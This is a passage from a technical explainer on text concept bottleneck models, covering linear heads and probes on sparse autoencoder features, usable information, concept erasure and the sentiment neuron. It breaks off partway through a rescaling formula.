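# Linear classifiers on unsupervised features as concept bottlenecks for text

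## What a concept bottleneck for text is, and where unsupervised features enter

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on concepts people can understand, then predicts a label from those scores alone. For a restaurant review, the concepts might be the food, the service and the noise, and the label might be the number of stars. The second step is usually a linear classifier, called the linear head, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone with the scores and weights can redo the prediction by hand.

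Early CBMs needed people to choose the concepts and label them in the training data. For text, researchers first handed much of that work to large language models. Some then dropped concept labels and turned to unsupervised features, which are dimensions that a model learns without such labels. Researchers look for a dimension's meaning afterwards, and it may not have one. A classifier's accuracy is limited by how much usable information these features carry about its target. A linear classifier can therefore also test whether a concept has been removed from features that should not contain it.

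### Two steps and a weighted sum

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its current form, though for images. Others had built similar models around 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the form f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to concept scores and f maps those scores to a label. In one of the paper's two tasks, x was a photograph of a bird, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and the label was one of 200 species. The other task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs.

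There are three ways to train the two parts. The independent scheme trains f on the true concept values and trains g separately. The sequential scheme trains g first, then trains f on g's predictions, including their errors. The joint scheme trains both together and lets the concepts shift a little if that improves label prediction. On the birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of photographs and the sequential model 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network with no concept training. On the x-rays, the joint model did no worse than the standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades compared with 0.441.

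The predicted label depends on the input only through the scores, so a user can overwrite a score that looks wrong and see how the prediction changes. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of the standard network.

Their bird model had a linear head (the x-ray model used a small three-layer network instead), and with a linear head the prediction has a simple form. Write $c_j$ for the score of feature $j$ on a given text, $W_{kj}$ for the weight that connects feature $j$ to class $k$, and $b_k$ for a constant. The score of class $k$ is

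$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\,c_j$$

and the contribution of feature $j$ to that class is the single product $W_{kj}\,c_j$, weight times activation.

Suppose a film review reads, "The two leads are superb and a few of the jokes land, but the plot collapses halfway through." A model has three features and one output, a score for "positive review", with a constant of −0.2.

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
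|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the acting | 2.0 | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| Humour | 0.5 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Complaint about the plot | 1.5 | −1.4 | −2.1 |

The contributions add up to 0.7, and the constant brings the score to 0.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns this score into a probability of about 0.62 that the review is positive. If a user decides the complaint should not count and sets its activation to zero, the score becomes 2.6 and the probability 0.93. The weight of −1.4 is the same for every review, but the contribution also depends on the activation, so it is −2.1 here and zero in a review that never mentions the plot.

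The names in the first column aren't used in the calculation. If the feature labelled "humour" actually responded to the word "few", every number in the table would stay the same, but the explanation would be wrong.

### How named concepts get their scores

In a text CBM, g usually starts from a language model. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. A classifier of whole texts needs one vector per text, so the token vectors are combined by pooling. Mean pooling averages each number over the tokens, and max pooling keeps its largest value. If a feature has the value 4 on one token of a 200-token review and zero elsewhere, its maximum is 4 and its mean is 0.02. If it has the value 4 on ten tokens, the maximum is still 4 but the mean rises to 0.2. Max pooling therefore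 preserves a feature that is active on only one token, but discards how many tokens it is active on.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, pool the embeddings of all tokens and pass the result through a layer with one output per concept. They train that layer on concept labels (positive, negative or unknown), which are laborious to collect because an annotator may have to read an entire review to label a single concept. Their method, C3M, therefore combines concepts and labels from people with ones from ChatGPT. For film reviews, people supplied four concepts (acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography) and labelled 100 reviews. The researchers then asked ChatGPT what else makes a film good or bad, which added concepts such as the soundtrack, and had it label more reviews after showing it three human-labelled examples.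 Because machine labels are noisy, C3M also trains on blends of human-labelled and machine-labelled texts.

With only the 100 labelled reviews, a C3M-style bottleneck on the language model BERT classified 77.4% of test reviews correctly. Adding the machine-labelled reviews and the blending raised this to 98.2%. Most of that gain probably comes from the extra reviews rather than the concepts, since BERT without a bottleneck improved from 80.5% to 98.9% with the same change. On restaurant reviews, where human labels were already plentiful, the machine labels could reduce accuracy. When Tan and colleagues added them without blending, the accuracy of a bottleneck on the related model RoBERTa fell from 71.0% to 69.9%. With blending, it rose to 72.9%.

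Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) introduced Text Bottleneck Models in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. These models need no human labels for concepts, because GPT-4 both proposes the concepts and scores each text on them. The search starts with no concepts and looks for training texts that the current model gets wrong even though they have similar concept scores. Two restaurant reviews may both praise the food and the atmosphere, while one gives three stars and the other five. GPT-4 reads such texts and proposes a concept that would tell them apart, in this case the variety of the menu. The concept stays only if it improves the classifier on a sample of training texts, and the search ends after 30 rounds. To score a text, GPT-4 answers one question per concept, and each answer becomes +1, −1 or 0. A linear or logistic regression on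 these numbers makes the prediction.

This worked well for sentiment classification, where the model averaged 89.6% accuracy over three datasets, against 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Over six other tasks it averaged 74.5% against 82.3%, and on fake news it trailed by almost 20 points. Ludan and colleagues suspect that some tasks do not break down into concepts whose effects simply add up. GPT-4's concept scores also agreed less with those of human annotators on fake news, with a median correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.81 on restaurant reviews. One fake news concept, "Fact Checking", required GPT-4 to judge claims it could not look up.

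With few exceptions, Ludan and colleagues trained on 250 texts per dataset because each query to GPT-4 cost money. Using the trained model is also expensive, since each new text needs a number of calls proportional to the number of concepts. *ClinStructor* (2025), which describes a competing system for clinical notes, raises the same objection, citing the repeated rounds of training and the small datasets.

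In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculated how many model calls a large dataset would require. DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, has 560,000 training texts. With 476 concepts and one call per text and concept, that comes to 266,560,000 calls. When they tried the approach with a smaller open model, 1,000 texts took 8.8 hours. At that rate, the full set would take about 4,900 hours.

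Their own classifier, the classification version of CB-LLMs, replaces the questions with a similarity measure. ChatGPT first lists concepts for each class, between 208 and 476 in total depending on the dataset. A sentence-embedding model, which maps a piece of text to a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, then embeds every concept and every training text. The score of concept $c_j$ on text $x$ is the dot product of the two vectors:

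$$S_j(x) = E(c_j)\cdot E(x)$$

This takes about 1.7 hours for all of DBpedia. Sun and colleagues correct the scores using the class labels, then train a bottleneck layer on top of a language model to reproduce them. They then set the trained layer's negative outputs to zero, because a negative amount of a concept could mean either its absence or its opposite. Finally, they train a sparse linear layer to predict the class, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

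Similarity is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure what a text asserts. In the finished film-review model, one of the texts that most strongly activate the neuron for "Clever and unexpected humor" is about humour, but it is a complaint about slapstick.

Later work has further reduced the labeling required. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) build concept labels with a small language model, without human labels or annotation by a large language model. Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, predict directly from the similarity between texts and concepts, which suits tasks with few examples. Reducing labeling does not solve the problem of missing concepts, however. When people or a language model must put concepts into words before texts can be scored on them, a concept that nobody thought of gets no score, so the head cannot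 use it. Tan and colleagues list missing concepts among the limitations of their method.

### Features first, names afterwards

The alternative is to start from the activations. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, does this in four steps. It collects activations on a body of text, learns recurring patterns in them, attaches readable labels to the patterns, and estimates how much each one matters to the output. The second step can use old statistical tools such as principal component analysis or clustering, but much recent work uses sparse autoencoders.

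A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $a$,

$$a \approx b + \sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

where each $d_j$ is a dictionary item, a fixed direction in the space of activations, and $z_j$ is the amount of it present on the current token. Nearly all the $z_j$ are zero. A dictionary item together with its value is a latent. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing $a$ with few active latents, and it needs only text for this, with no list of concepts and no concept labels. The example in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a sense of scale. A classifier of news articles produces 768 numbers per token, and an SAE rewrites them with 6,144 latents, of which at most eight are active at once.

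Ideally, each latent stands for one thing a person could name. To find out what a latent responds to, an analyst reads the tokens that activate it and the surrounding words. Training does not guarantee that these will show a single, clear meaning.

Building a text classifier this way takes only a few more steps. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) runs an SAE on every token, max-pools each latent over the text, rescales the results so that strong latents do not dominate weak ones, and trains a head on a selection of them. It then names only the few dozen selected latents. This resembles the sequential scheme of Koh and colleagues, which trains the features first and the head second, but no concept loss tied these features to a meaning. The contribution formula still holds exactly, but what its terms represent is an empirical question, and whether such a classifier deserves the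 name "concept bottleneck" depends on the answer.

### Head and probe

A linear classifier on unsupervised features can serve as a head or a probe. A head makes the prediction that people want, such as the topic of an article. A linear probe tests whether the features encode some property. A researcher holds the features fixed, trains a linear classifier to predict the property from them, and takes its accuracy on new texts as evidence of whether the features encode it. Koh and colleagues used probes in this way. Linear probes on their standard bird network got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got 3.1% to 3.4% wrong, so the attributes were less accessible in the standard network. Probes on SAE latents are usually compared with a raw-activation probe, which is the same kind of classifier trained on the language model's own activations.

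Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) raises a similar worry that discovered concepts in general may not affect the model's decision. A linear classifier on the features avoids this problem for its own predictions, because it computes them from the features. But it doesn't show what the underlying language model would have done with those features.

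The desired result also differs between the two jobs. Someone building a topic classifier wants high accuracy, but a researcher who has tried to remove a concept from a set of features wants a probe for that concept to fail. Sun and colleagues use a linear classifier in the second way when training their text-generating model, which has unlabelled dimensions alongside the named concepts. Those dimensions should contain no information about the concepts.

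Both jobs depend on concept content, the information about the target concept that the features carry. If the features record a film's genre and length but nothing about the reviewer's opinion, and opinion does not vary with genre or length, neither a head predicting sentiment from them nor a probe for sentiment can do better than guessing. Adding one latent that activates on the word "dull" would improve both by the same amount, because they are the same classifier when the texts and labels are the same. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the features may lack the content or may hold it in a form that is not linearly readable, meaning that no weighted sum can use it.

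## Theory: what a linear classifier can and cannot read from unsupervised features

A linear head on SAE latents can fail either because information about the concept was lost between the text and the latents, or because the latents contain that information in a form the head cannot read.

### Information can only shrink along the way

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another on average. Write $X$ for the text, $A$ for the activations of all its tokens, $Z$ for the latents and $Y$ for the label. The data-processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) restate in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, holds that no computation on data can increase its mutual information with another variable. The language model computes $A$ from $X$ and the SAE computes $Z$ from $A$, so

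$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;A) \le I(Y;X).$$

An SAE's latents cannot contain more information about an article's topic than the activations they are computed from, even if the SAE computes 6,144 latents from 768 activations. Max-pooled latents can still contain more than mean-pooled activations, because the data processing inequality limits them to the information in all the tokens' activations, not to the information in their mean.

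Suppose half the reviews in a collection are positive, and a binary feature copies the label with 10% errors in each class. Without the feature, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. With it, the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the feature carries about 0.53 bits. The best rule is to copy the feature, which gives 90% accuracy, and no head can do better with this feature alone. If a further step copied the feature with another 10% errors, the information would fall to 0.32 bits and the best accuracy to 82%.

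Features that carry the same number of bits can allow different accuracies, though. A feature that gave the correct label on 53% of reviews and was blank on the rest would also carry 0.53 bits. A head using it could reach only about 77% accuracy, because it would have to guess on the other 47%.

The inequality is also a weak guide to how well a simple classifier will perform. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) show that BERT's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Their argument assumes that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions, which is almost certainly true, so someone with unlimited computing power could recover the words from the vectors. They conclude that anyone who wants to measure information should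 use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They add that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction, which is the quantity that matters for a linear head.

### One bit that a weighted sum cannot use

Negation is a small example. Suppose the phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" are equally common. Let $a$ be 1 if a phrase contains "good" and 0 if it contains "bad", and let $b$ be 1 if it contains "not" and 0 otherwise.

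| Phrase | $a$ | $b$ | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| not good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not bad | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The label is $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Together the bits determine the label, so they carry one bit of information about it, but either bit alone carries none. A logistic model on $a$ and $b$ cannot use this information, because a higher weight on $a$ improves the prediction for "good" but worsens the prediction for "not good" by at least as much. The best fit sets both weights to zero and gives every phrase a probability of 0.5. The log loss, which is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the correct label, is then 1 bit, the same as with no features.

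Xu and colleagues offer a measure that captures this difference. They fix a set $V$ of models that the reader may use and define

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X),$$

where $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest expected log loss that any model in $V$ can reach with $X$, and $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest without it. If $V$ contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information, and the bits $a$ and $b$ score 1. If $V$ contains only logistic models, they score 0. This gives "linearly readable" a precise meaning, and the quantity is easier to estimate from a sample than mutual information when there are many features.

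Usable information can increase with processing. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but a reader without the key cannot use it until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this increase does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

SAE latents can do the same. A standard SAE computes each latent by taking a weighted sum of the activations, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. If the activations contain $a$ and $b$, a latent could compute

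$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

which is 1 for "not good" and 0 for the other three phrases. The label is then exactly $a + b - 2h$. A linear head with access to $a$, $b$ and $h$ makes no errors, while a raw-activation probe on $a$ and $b$ gains nothing in log loss. Latents can therefore beat raw activations in principle, provided that training happens to produce a useful latent of this kind.

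### When the class means are equal

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor $b + Wx$, where $x$ is the feature vector, beats the best constant predictor under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean feature vector. Equivalently, no feature has any covariance with the label. A loss is convex in the prediction if the loss at an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Log loss and squared error are both convex.

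If all classes have the same mean feature vector, then for any linear predictor, some constant prediction does at least as well. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its class cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Since the predictor is linear, that average is the prediction at the class's mean feature vector, which is the same for every class. Conversely, if zero weights are optimal for log loss, the loss has zero slope with respect to every weight at that point, and Belrose and colleagues show that this forces the class means to be equal.

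The four phrases meet the condition. The positive ones have feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the negative ones have (1, 1) and (0, 0), and both pairs average (0.5, 0.5). Yet the linear rule "call a phrase positive if $a + b$ exceeds 0.5" classifies three of the four correctly.

There is no contradiction, because accuracy does not correspond to a convex loss. It depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls, not on how far away it is. The score $a + b - 0.5$ is 0.5 for both positive phrases, and −0.5 and 1.5 for the negative ones. Both classes have a mean score of 0.5, but three scores are on the correct side and the fourth is wrong by a wide margin. Log loss penalises that margin. If the logistic function converts these scores into probabilities, the loss is 1.13 bits per phrase, worse than the 1 bit for a constant guess. A logistic probe trained to the optimum would therefore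 ignore both features, while weights chosen to maximise accuracy could reach 75%.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes further limits of the theorem, which underlies several methods of concept erasure. Equal means in one sample do not guarantee equal means in new data, and a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept. The theorem also does not cover measures of ranking. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 0 and 3 in one class and 1, 1 and 1 in the other. Both means are 1, but a random member of the second class has a two-thirds chance of outranking a random member of the first.

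Their own theorem concerns subgroups. Suppose texts belong to two topics and some contain a sensitive concept. Suppose also that, within each topic, the mean feature vector is the same whether or not the concept is present, and call the two topic means $m_0$ and $m_1$. If topic 1 makes up a share $\pi_1$ of the texts with the concept and $\pi_0$ of those without it, the overall means of the two groups differ by

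$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

When a concept is associated with a topic and the features keep a linear signal for the topic, texts with and without the concept cannot have the same mean features both overall and within each topic. A probe that fails on a whole collection may therefore succeed on part of it. For example, among the phrases without "not", the label equals $a$.

### Why linear readouts often work on transformers

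Linear probes often succeed on language models, even though a linear model can fail to detect a single bit of information in its input. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute this success to the architecture. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector. Later parts of the model, including the final step that scores every possible next token, read that vector through linear maps.

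They call a feature communicable if it occurs in more than one context and one of these linear maps can recover it. They prove that the part of the activations relevant to such a feature lies in the same subspace in every context. If the model computes the feature as a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ of the activations $h$, changing $h$ at right angles to $w$ does not change the result, so the relevant part must lie along $w$ in every context.

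The definition of "communicable" includes linear readability, so the theorem describes the geometry of features that the model reads linearly. It does not show that sarcasm, or any other target concept, is such a feature. Transformers also contain small nonlinear networks, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which could use content in XOR form.

Saurez and colleagues tested the role of the linear output by training a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97 with an MLP output instead of a linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on its hidden states reached only about 20%. The probe succeeded in exactly the runs where the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern. A model can evidently solve a task without making the answer linearly readable, at least when its output layer doesn't require it.

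Their evidence from language is more encouraging for linear probes. They compared LLaMA3-8B's vectors for country names with its vectors for indirect descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5% of the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), the vectors for names were on average more similar to those for descriptions of the same country than to those for descriptions of other countries. But unlike countries, many concepts that matter to a text classifier don't have their own names.

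Even when a model does store a concept as a direction, a linear probe may not recover it cleanly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the activation vector as a sum $\sum_j z_j a_j$, where $z_j$ is the amount of concept $j$ and $a_j$ its direction. A linear probe $b_i$ for concept $i$ then returns

$$b_i \cdot \sum_j z_j a_j = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j).$$

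The last term is interference from other concepts. A model with more concepts than dimensions cannot set all of it to zero, but it can keep the total small if few concepts are active at once.

Suppose at most $k$ of $m$ concepts are active. A suitable nonlinear method can recover all of them from on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions, and that on the order of $k^2\log m$ is enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 50 active concepts require something like 2,500 dimensions instead of 50. These are worst-case results, since the probes must work for every combination of $k$ concepts, and real texts may be easier.

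The lower bound also applies to a probe with a constant and an activation function such as ReLU. A standard SAE latent has this form, so a single latent is subject to much the same interference as a linear probe. A head that combines several latents is less restricted because it can represent functions that no single latent can, as in the negation example.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

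An SAE can also lose a concept that a linear probe on the activations reads without difficulty, because the SAE's training objective does not mention the target. In the version that *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives, the loss for an activation vector $a$ and its reconstruction $\hat a$ is

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each unit of latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero.

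A simplified calculation illustrates which concepts this favours, though no real SAE meets its assumptions exactly. Suppose each concept has its own direction of length 1, all these directions are at right angles to each other, and the dictionary has room for one more latent. A concept appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $s$ and is absent from the rest.

Without a latent for the concept, the SAE misses it completely and pays an error of $s^2$ each time it appears. With a latent of value $z$, the cost is $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $z = s - \lambda/2$, as long as $s$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, and the cost becomes $\lambda s - \lambda^2/4$. The average saving per token is therefore

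$$p\left(s^2 - \lambda s + \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = p\left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

If $s$ is $\lambda/2$ or less, the best value of $z$ is zero and the latent saves nothing. With $\lambda = 0.4$, three imaginary concepts compare as follows.

| Concept | Frequency $p$ | Strength $s$ | Latent value | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common topic | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.064 |
| Rare concept | 0.001 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.0032 |
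| Frequent but faint concept | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The common topic gets the free latent, even though the rare concept is twice as strong. The rare concept would need a strength of 8.2 to match the topic's saving. How well it predicts the label is not part of the calculation.

A concept can be rare by this measure and still matter in many texts, because the SAE's loss is computed per token. Suppose one review in five mentions a refund, in a single token out of 200, so the concept's frequency is 0.001. A head that has to predict whether a review mentions a refund may then have no latent for refunds, while a probe on the raw activations could still read the concept from its direction. The head might partly make up for this with latents for related topics, such as complaints about delivery.

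The latent values in the table are also 0.2 below the true strengths. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the penalty rewards smaller values even when the same latents stay active. Gated SAEs avoid this by determining whether a latent is active separately from estimating its size. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents on each token. Neither change removes the preference for common and strong concepts. With $\lambda$ set to zero, the calculation still gives savings of 0.1 for the topic and 0.004 for the rare concept. In a TopK SAE, a concept's latent must also be among the $k$ largest on its token.

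The choice of latents becomes less predictable once concepts overlap. If "good" and "not" have directions at right angles to each other, two latents of value 1 describe "not good" at a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing midway between them needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The L1 penalty can therefore encourage a latent for the combination, which would help a head with negation but would not match either word on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that in the extreme case, where two features always occur together, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. A head trained on such a merged latent would fail when one feature appeared without the other.

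In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that SAEs with suitable sparsity recover more and more "atomic" features as they grow, starting with the most prevalent in the training data. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ atomic features from a fixed set, whose directions are distinct enough to tell such sums apart. For the basic version of the result, they also assume that for any two features, some texts contain one without the other. They illustrate the intuition with vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then need another word to cancel the sidewalk whenever a tree stood alone, so separate words are more efficient.

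Tests of the theory used two text-embedding models and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features recovered by SAEs of size 4K had matches in all five larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. In three hierarchies, including geography and species, the largest SAEs recovered broad and narrow categories best, and some broad features that disappeared at medium sizes reappeared at larger ones. This supports the view that whether an SAE omits a feature depends partly on its dictionary size. But a match between two SAEs does not prove that the shared feature is atomic, since similar training could produce similar artefacts.

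### Many sets of features fit the same data

Even an SAE that preserves all the information need not divide it into concepts that people would recognise. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues studied this problem in earlier image models in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They call features disentangled if a change in one underlying factor, such as an object's colour, changes only one feature. They prove that if the factors are statistically independent and there are no other restrictions on the models or the data, there are infinitely many ways to mix all the factors together and still produce exactly the same distribution of observations. An algorithm given only the observations therefore cannot distinguish the original factors from the mixtures.

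For example, two independent, normally distributed factors with equal variance form a round cloud of points when plotted, and the cloud looks the same after a 45-degree rotation. If the original axes were the quality of a film's acting and the quality of its plot, the rotated axes would be their scaled sum and difference.

Such a rotation does not change a linear head's accuracy, because the head can rotate its weights to match, but it does change the explanation. A head that depended only on acting would now show two contributions, one from the sum and one from the difference, and neither feature could accurately be called "acting". Nonlinear mixing could also reduce accuracy by making the target no longer linearly readable.

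Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven image datasets. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the method's main penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Higher disentanglement also did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples, although they caution that few of their models were well disentangled.

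These were all variational autoencoders, which are not trained to find sparse features. The theorem does not rule out methods that make further assumptions, and the same group's *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that suitable assumptions about models and data may be enough in practice. Sparsity is one such assumption. If only a few factors are active at a time, describing the same text with rotated factors usually takes more active features, so an SAE's sparsity objective tends to favor the original axes.

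Peng and colleagues turn this into a uniqueness theorem. If their atomic features exist and occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer active features per text. A smaller dictionary could reproduce them only by using at least twice as many active features for some texts. They acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the assumptions, especially since SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn different features.

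*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) also begins with the problem that many dictionaries fit equally well. It describes CBMs and SAEs as two ways of choosing a cone, the set of all weighted sums of some directions with weights of zero or more. In two dimensions, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate the upper right quarter of the plane. This cone contains (1, 1) but not (1, −1), which would need a negative weight. CBM training uses concept labels to help set the directions, and SAE training sets them by reconstructing activations sparsely.

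They propose using CBMs to check SAEs. If a few SAE directions, combined with nonnegative weights, can rebuild the direction of a human-chosen concept, the SAE has probably found something meaningful. They do not treat the CBM as ground truth, since it reflects the choices of the people who defined its concepts. Its scores may also carry information beyond the concepts they were trained to predict, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*.

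Rocchi and colleagues developed the cone account for images. It assumes that concept scores are nonnegative, that the underlying factors are independent, and that concepts can be read linearly from the activations. Not every text model meets these assumptions; for example, the Text Bottleneck Models of Ludan and colleagues use −1 as a concept score. A linear head can also give latents negative weights, so it can sometimes read a concept whose direction lies outside the SAE's cone.

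The directions themselves are also hard to compare, because a CBM uses its concept directions to read scores from activations, while an SAE uses its dictionary directions to rebuild activations from latents. Garg and colleagues show that the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the model stores it. In their example, the stored directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, so a probe for "cat" must be at right angles to the stored direction for "happy" to avoid interference, which moves it away from the stored direction for "cat". A CBM and an SAE could therefore identify exactly the same texts as mentioning cats and still assign the concept different directions.

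## How text classifiers are built on discovered features, and how accurate they are

Researchers fitted sparse linear classifiers to unsupervised text features several years before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models. The best-known early example is a film-review classifier that needed only one feature.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it as a vector of 4,096 numbers, called units. It learned only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character), without sentiment labels.

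The classifier is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on its weights, fitted to the final values of the network's units after the network has processed each text. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, it labelled 91.8% of sentences correctly as positive or negative, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, an ensemble of 30 models. Training on a few hundred labelled sentences was enough to beat every earlier result.

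Radford and colleagues checked which units contributed most and found that one stood out. Its final values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network generated text, the sentiment of the generated reviews changed to match, although some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences.

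A linear classifier reaches 92.30% accuracy with the sentiment unit alone and 92.88% with all 4,096 units, so the other 4,095 units add little that a linear classifier can use. Radford and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that the unit holds almost all the sentiment information the network retains, but comparing two linear classifiers would not have revealed sentiment content stored in a nonlinear form.

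The features were less useful on text unlike the training data. The classifier reached 91.4% accuracy on a set of Amazon product reviews, five points above the previous best. But on MPQA, a test of opinion polarity, it reached 88.5%, about five points below a model trained for the task. It did worst at judging how closely two sentences are related in meaning. The sentences in that test described images and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". The classifier's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the correct scores, compared with 0.86 for features from a model trained on books.

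Reviews of businesses on Yelp were an intermediate case. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of examples grew ten-thousandfold. With all the training data, accuracy was 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most common short sequences of words. Radford and colleagues think missing content partly explains this, since product reviews do not discuss a restaurant's hospitality, location or atmosphere. They also suspect that the network's summary gives too much weight to the last few sentences of a long review. They add that a linear classifier on fixed features eventually stops benefiting from more labels.

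### From a text to a linear head

The sentiment neuron was unusual in responding mostly to one concept. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* that single units often respond to several unrelated things, which is why later work turned to SAE latents. Building a classifier on latents involves a series of choices, each of which can lose content that later steps cannot restore.

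The builder first chooses a language model and a layer. Le Bail and colleagues trained their method separately at every layer of two models. Concepts from the last layers reproduced the models' decisions best, and performance generally fell towards the early layers, where the activations have not yet combined information from the whole sentence. The builder also decides whether to fine-tune the language model on the task or leave it frozen, which affects accuracy a great deal.

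The next step is to choose a dictionary of features. Using an existing SAE trained on general text takes the least compute. Stammer and colleagues did this for AnyBottle, with an SAE that has 64,512 latents. However, such an SAE may lack concepts that are rare in general text but common in the task. Training a new SAE on the task's own texts avoids this problem, but the task may have only tens of thousands of texts. Le Bail and colleagues found that an SAE trained many times over on so few texts develops latents that are active on a large share of the dataset, so they do little to distinguish one text from another.

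AnyBottle fine-tunes a general SAE on the task. Stammer and colleagues replace a trained classifier's input with the SAE's reconstruction and penalise any change in the classifier's output. This makes the latents more relevant to the task, but it also makes them depend on the class labels used to train the classifier, even though nobody has supplied concept labels.

The third choice is how to get from many tokens to one vector per text. Max pooling and mean pooling each discard information, as the film-review examples above showed. Le Bail and colleagues avoid pooling by using the activations of a single token. In a model such as BERT, this is a special token that summarises the text, and in a text-generating model it is the last token before the label. This method loses any information that the language model has not carried over to that token.

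Rescaling comes next. If $c_{ij}$ is the pooled activation of latent $j$ on text $i$, AnyBottle computes

$$\tilde c_{ij} = \min\left(\frac{c_{ij}}{\pi_j + \epsilon},\, 1\right),$$

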